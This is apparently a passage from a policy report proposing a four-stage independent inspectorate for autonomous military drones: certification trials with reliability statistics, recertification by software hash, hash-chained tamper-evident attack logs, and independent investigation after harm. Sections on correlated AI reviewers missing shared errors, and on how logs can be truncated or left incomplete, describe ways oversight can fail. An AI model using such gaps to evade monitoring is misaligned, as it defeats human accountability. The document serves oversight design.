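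*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system, including autonomous weapons, to a legally responsible person. Software would check the system's actions against legal rules while the system operates, and the system could lose its authority to act. However, a drone out of radio contact would not receive the revocation.

Several writers concentrate on testing and human judgement:

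- Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* recommends a stronger Pentagon test office, time limits on urgent exceptions to senior review, and technical experts who work for Congress.
- FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* wants the department, not its vendors, to lead the tests and to continue them after purchase.
- Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor who once flew Navy fighters, weighs human certification against the more familiar standard of meaningful human control.
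- ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to set a minimum time for decisions about autonomous lethal attacks.

The American rules on national-security AI refer to an "independent reviewing authority" and give agencies wide discretion to waive the safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

### A construction in four stages

These ideas can form a single check with four stages. None of these works proposes the whole check, and its deadlines and test standards are only examples. Congress would create an inspectorate outside the Department of Defense, with its own budget, security-cleared engineers and lawyers, and members who serve fixed terms.

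| Stage | Body | Access | Legal power | If the department refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Certification board | Software, test data, test range and weapons review | Grants or withholds a certificate | No certificate, so no money to buy or deploy the weapon |
| Renewal after a material change | Certification board | Every new software version | Decides whether the change needs new trials | The certificate does not cover the new version |
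| Records | Records office | Codes that seal the records at once; the records later | Demands any record by a deadline | The board suspends the certificate |
| Investigation after harm | Investigators who took no part in the approval | Records, software, wreckage and witnesses | Issues subpoenas and suspends certificates | The suspension continues, and a court can order disclosure |

Congress would make the weapon's funding conditional on the certificate, so the department could not waive the requirement alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for them, and Congress already decides which weapons to pay for. A president might still object that he commands the armed forces and outsiders may not choose their weapons. Because of these powers, Congress could defend a condition on a type of weapon much more easily than a power to call off a particular attack,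 which this proposal does not include.

Deciding where in the government to put the inspectorate is harder. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, which probably includes licensing weapons. If the inspectorate belongs to the executive branch instead, the president may claim the right to dismiss its members. Since 2020 the Court has struck down limits on presidents' power to dismiss the heads of two other agencies.

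A funding condition would give the president a reason to keep the inspectorate staffed, because without members it could not issue certificates and new weapons would have to wait. The nuclear safety board, by contrast, loses its formal powers when it lacks members. The president could still appoint friendlier inspectors, though the Senate would have to confirm them if the law also barred temporary appointees.

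### Approval before fielding

Suppose the Army applies for a certificate for the tank-hunting drone. The board wants to know how often the drone would attack a civilian vehicle that came into view, and it sets a limit of one mistake in 1,000 encounters.

Let *p* be the chance of a mistake in one trial. The drone gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

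(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the Army needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the drone makes one mistake, the Army needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

This standard is not very strict. If 200 drones each pass 50 civilian vehicles, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten mistaken attacks on average.

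The trials also have to include enough cases where the drone could make the mistake being tested. If the drone saw a real tank in 2,700 of the 3,000 trials, only 300 tested whether it would spare a civilian vehicle, and the bound on the rate of wrongly attacking one is 3/300, or 1%. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that do not separate false alarms from missed detections can support "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

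The formula assumes one trial's result does not help predict the next. Flying 3,000 times over the same five tractors would break that assumption. If the drone always reacts to a given tractor in the same way, the Army has effectively run five trials, and the exact upper bound is about 45%. The board should therefore choose the vehicles and routes itself and keep some of them secret until the day of the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more cautious calculations for tests that may be related.

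#### Why each setting needs its own trials

Testing a system in summer farmland reveals little about how it will perform in snow. Software developed under Project Maven recognised tanks about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions but only 30% in snow, according to press reports cited by the Brennan Center for Justice. Soldiers recognised them 84% of the time. An Air Force system for spotting missile threats was right only 25% of the time on footage shot from a different angle from its training footage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives a similar example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

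Salako and Muhammad divide a vehicle's operation into narrow sets of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at a given speed with a given software version. If the Army splits 3,000 clean trials equally among farmland, snow, desert and towns, each setting gets 750, and the bound for each is 0.4%. Meeting the board's limit in all four would take 12,000 trials. Simulation could supply many of them, but the board would need enough live flights to know whether the simulator reproduces the real camera's mistakes. The certificate should list the settings the Army has tested, and the drone should not search for targets by itself anywhere else.

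#### Delay in wartime

Thousands of trials take time, and soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon that works. The Army could reduce this risk by using the drone immediately with an operator approving each target, since that use would not require a certificate. But that would not help if jamming cut the operator's link, and jamming is one of the main reasons to want an autonomous drone.

In an emergency, the board could issue a provisional certificate within three days. The certificate might allow autonomous attacks for 60 days in an area that civilians had left, and it would lapse unless the Army finished the trials. This would follow the Brennan Center's advice to limit urgent exceptions to genuine emergencies. Some commanders would still have to wait for a weapon that later proved safe, and no design can entirely prevent such delays.

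#### Finding inspectors and keeping them independent

The board would struggle to hire enough experts. Kane and Chaudhry find that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. They also report that the test office dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list after Hegseth cut its staff. In March 2026 the Brennan Center reported that the office oversaw 268 weapons, almost six for each of its 46 remaining posts. A new inspectorate could start with the few weapons that need a senior review and borrow specialists with security clearances from national laboratories. It and the companies it inspects would still compete to hire the same engineers.

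Those companies might also capture the inspectorate, so that its staff come to see their job as getting weapons approved. The Brennan Center warns that some industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. It compares this with the American aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing do some of its own oversight, which experts think contributed to two fatal crashes. The department has also relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Inspectors would need to be barred from working for weapons suppliers for some years after they leave, and the board should publish how often it refuses a certificate.

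Separate employers and budgets may not be enough if the inspectors use the same AI as the builders. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes this argument about software security. Suppose a drone is tested in many scenes, one in ten of them snowy. It makes mistakes in 10% of the snowy scenes and in none of the others, so its overall error rate is 1%. The inspectors review videos of the tests with a related model that misses every mistake in snow but would catch any mistake elsewhere. The model's average miss rate across all scenes is 10%, but it misses all of the drone's mistakes because they all occur in snow.

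If the two failures were independent, a mistake would go undetected in only 0.1% of scenes (1% × 10%). Because both models fail in snow, it goes undetected in 1% of scenes, ten times as many. Ghanem would test for this by planting known faults and checking whether the reviewer misses the builder's faults more often than others. People could also watch a random sample of the videos as a safeguard, if they gave their answers before seeing the model's.

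### Renewal after a material change

The results of the 3,000 trials apply only to the software version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that reliability evidence must come from the version being assessed, and that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components because engineers cannot explain what has changed inside them.

If the Army can run 100 trials a week, testing one version takes 30 weeks. If it also changes the software every week, each version gets just 100 trials. A week without mistakes then supports an upper bound of only 3% on the error rate, or 30 mistakes in 1,000 encounters. Even if all 3,000 trials flown over 30 weeks are free of mistakes, the Army will not have shown that any version meets the limit.

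Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have found ways to carry some evidence from one version to the next. One method assumes that the new version is an improvement, but with a retrained model, that is often what the board needs to find out. Retraining on new pictures of camouflaged tanks might help the drone find tanks but also make it more likely to attack a tractor under a tarpaulin.

Under Schiff's bill, the department would still decide when a changed weapon needs a new review, using roughly the directive's present test. In the four-stage construction, the Army would report every new version and the board would decide whether it needs a new review. The certificate would include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the approved software. A drone whose software gave a different hash would have no valid certificate for autonomous attacks.

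The Army could keep its weekly updates if engineers separated the drone's software into parts. They might update the radio or navigation software every week after routine checks, and target recognition only every few months, after full trials. The weekly changes would have to leave target recognition unaffected. A navigation change that made the drone fly lower, for example, could affect it by changing the angle from which the camera saw vehicles.

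A rival that accepts no check could update target recognition faster. This is the best argument for keeping the list of material changes short. It is a weaker argument for having no check, because an American drone could still misidentify a tractor whatever the rival does. Unlike an arms control agreement, a national certificate doesn't depend on other countries' compliance.

Inspectors would also need to know that the drone was running the software it reported. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that might one day prove how a military system is configured. It calls this use speculative, partly because an army might swap the chip in a conflict. For now, inspectors would have to open a random sample of drones and compare their software with the approved copy.

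### Records that the operator cannot alter unnoticed

An army that keeps its own records can change them after a bad strike. To make such changes detectable, each log entry can be given a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash. Changing an entry then changes every hash that follows, so somebody outside the army who holds the latest hash can detect the change.

The following table uses a simplified version. Each entry has a number, which is added to 7 times the previous hash. The last two digits of the sum are the entry's hash.

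| Log entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, officer orders the search | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 10:09, drone selects a vehicle | 45 | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 10:10, drone attacks | 30 | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

The drone's control station sends the final hash, 33, to the inspectorate. If somebody later changes the middle entry from 45 to 46, its hash becomes 30 and the last one becomes 40. The inspectorate compares 40 with 33 and knows that the log has changed. This example has only 100 possible hashes, so a cheat could easily find a false entry that gives the same final hash, but real hashes are so long that nobody can do this in practice.

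The method is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on proving when a document was created, and a related system now operates across the internet.

The chain would protect little if the Army kept the only copy. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that someone who controls both the log and the means of checking it can rewrite an entry and recalculate every hash after it. They can also cut off the end of the log, because a shortened chain is still valid. The inspectorate therefore has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

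#### Sealing the record of an attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty requiring a person to control every attack, and a way to use hashes to prove afterwards that a person did. The army would keep the full record of each attack, including what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. A "glass box", a device with hardware and software open to inspection, would store only the record's hash and the time. A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired.

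The operator's command would have to come before the shot. Inspectors would collect the hashes regularly and could later ask for the full record of any attack, at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects this delay to be months, probably not much more than a year. The scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how an army might cheat.

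An approved autonomous drone has no operator command for each target, so its record would instead contain the officer's order, the permitted area and time, the software version, and the picture and label that led to the attack. A drone that destroys itself would have to send this record to its control station first, as Altmann suggests for remotely operated weapons. If an enemy jammed the link, the last part of the record would be lost with the drone.

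The scheme answers the objection about leaks fairly well, because a thief who stole the inspectorate's hashes could not reconstruct the pictures or the orders from them. The number and timing of the hashes might still reveal when an offensive had begun, so the control stations could send them in batches padded with dummy entries.

#### What the chain cannot prove

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the inspectorate received the hash, but the record may have been wrong from the start. The chain would preserve errors such as a bus logged as a tank, a false position from a jammed satellite receiver, or a wrong time from a faulty clock.

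The chain also cannot show that an event was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar recorder for AI agents, explicitly does not guarantee that every event will reach the recorder. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that auditors can test whether a log is complete only by comparing it with a record that the audited system does not write.

For the drone, that record could be the ammunition store's inventory. If a unit received 200 drones and has 140 left, it has used or lost 60. If the log accounts for only 52, the Army has to explain the other eight. The storekeepers also work for the Army, so the inspectorate would want the manufacturer's delivery figures and an occasional count of its own.

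A log also cannot show what an officer understood. ARI's minimum decision time would at least be easy to check, because the log would show how long the officer had before approving a target, but the officer could still spend all of that time looking at something else.

### Investigation after harm

The Brennan Center points out that the military has no independent process for investigating how AI contributes to lethal targeting errors. Suppose a drone destroys a bus, and survivors send photographs to a human rights group, which passes them to the inspectorate. Under the four-stage design, investigators who had no part in certifying the drone would take the case, so nobody would have to review their own approval.

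The investigators ask the Army for the record of the attack, and its hash matches the one the inspectorate holds. The record shows that the drone labelled the bus as a tank. They run the stored copy of the software on the same picture and get the same label. They then find that the certificate covers farmland and desert but not snow. The Army used the drone in conditions it had not tested, so the investigators suspend autonomous use by that unit until it explains why. Prosecutors would still decide whether the commander broke the law.

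The case would be harder if the Army had no record. Zhao distinguishes three findings about a claim: the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or leaves it undecidable. An investigator who cannot find the record may have to call the Army's account undecidable. If that finding closed the case, an army would have a reason to lose records. The law should therefore suspend the certificate when a required record is missing, unless the Army can show that the enemy or an accident destroyed it.

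A suspension in the middle of a battle could endanger troops who depend on the drone. The suspension should apply only to autonomous attacks, so that operators could still approve each target. A court could also lift it quickly if the investigators had acted without evidence.

Investigators need information from insiders as well as survivors. Schiff's bill would give people who develop or use military AI a way to report concerns to oversight officials, anonymously when appropriate. But under the bill, confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". If that exception covers reports of someone else's misconduct, whistleblowers would lose confidentiality when they most needed it.

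The bus passengers' families would probably want more than a suspension. The proposal on cyber weapons would make a state responsible for harm that a weapon causes within its authorised limits, even if no person chose the specific target. A similar rule for drones would stop the department from blaming the software for a mistake that the department's own settings allowed. Foreign families would still need a court or claims body willing to hear their case.

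### What a departing developer could still do

Suppose a commercial developer supplied the drone's recognition model, and the department now wants to hold the parameters and do its own retraining. The developer will soon be unable to observe the system, but it could accept three duties before the handover.

The developer could **hand over its test results** to the inspectorate, including the failures. These would show the board which weaknesses to examine, such as consistently poor performance in snow. Access to these results is not secure at present. Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned in 2025 that a defence bill would reduce data disclosures and testing requirements. A contract can enforce this duty fairly easily by making the final payment conditional on the inspectorate confirming that it has the results. After the handover,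 little is left to enforce, because the developer has no results for the retrained model.

A developer could **make delivery conditional on outside review** by keeping the model's parameters until the board had approved the drone. This would be a powerful check until delivery and a much weaker one afterwards. A licence might still forbid the department to use a retrained model without a new certificate, but the developer would have to discover the breach. Even then, if the US government infringes a company's patent or copyright, the company can generally sue only for money, not for an order to stop. A developer that insisted on the condition could also lose the contract to a competitor that did not.

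The developer could **report known faults** after it left. This duty would stay useful the longest, because the developer would probably still sell related models to other customers and learn from their complaints. If a delivery company found that a sister model mistook snow-covered vans for lorries, the developer could warn the inspectorate without knowing anything about the drone's missions. A contract could impose this duty for, say, ten years, with a financial penalty for hiding a fault. The contract would also have to let the developer share classified details with the inspectorate.

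If all three duties exist only in a contract between the developer and the department, those two parties can agree to delete them. Congress could prevent this by requiring the clauses by law and giving the inspectorate its own right to enforce them. It could also require the drone's certificate to be reopened whenever a fault is reported, because a contract can oblige the developer to report a fault but cannot make the department ground the drone.
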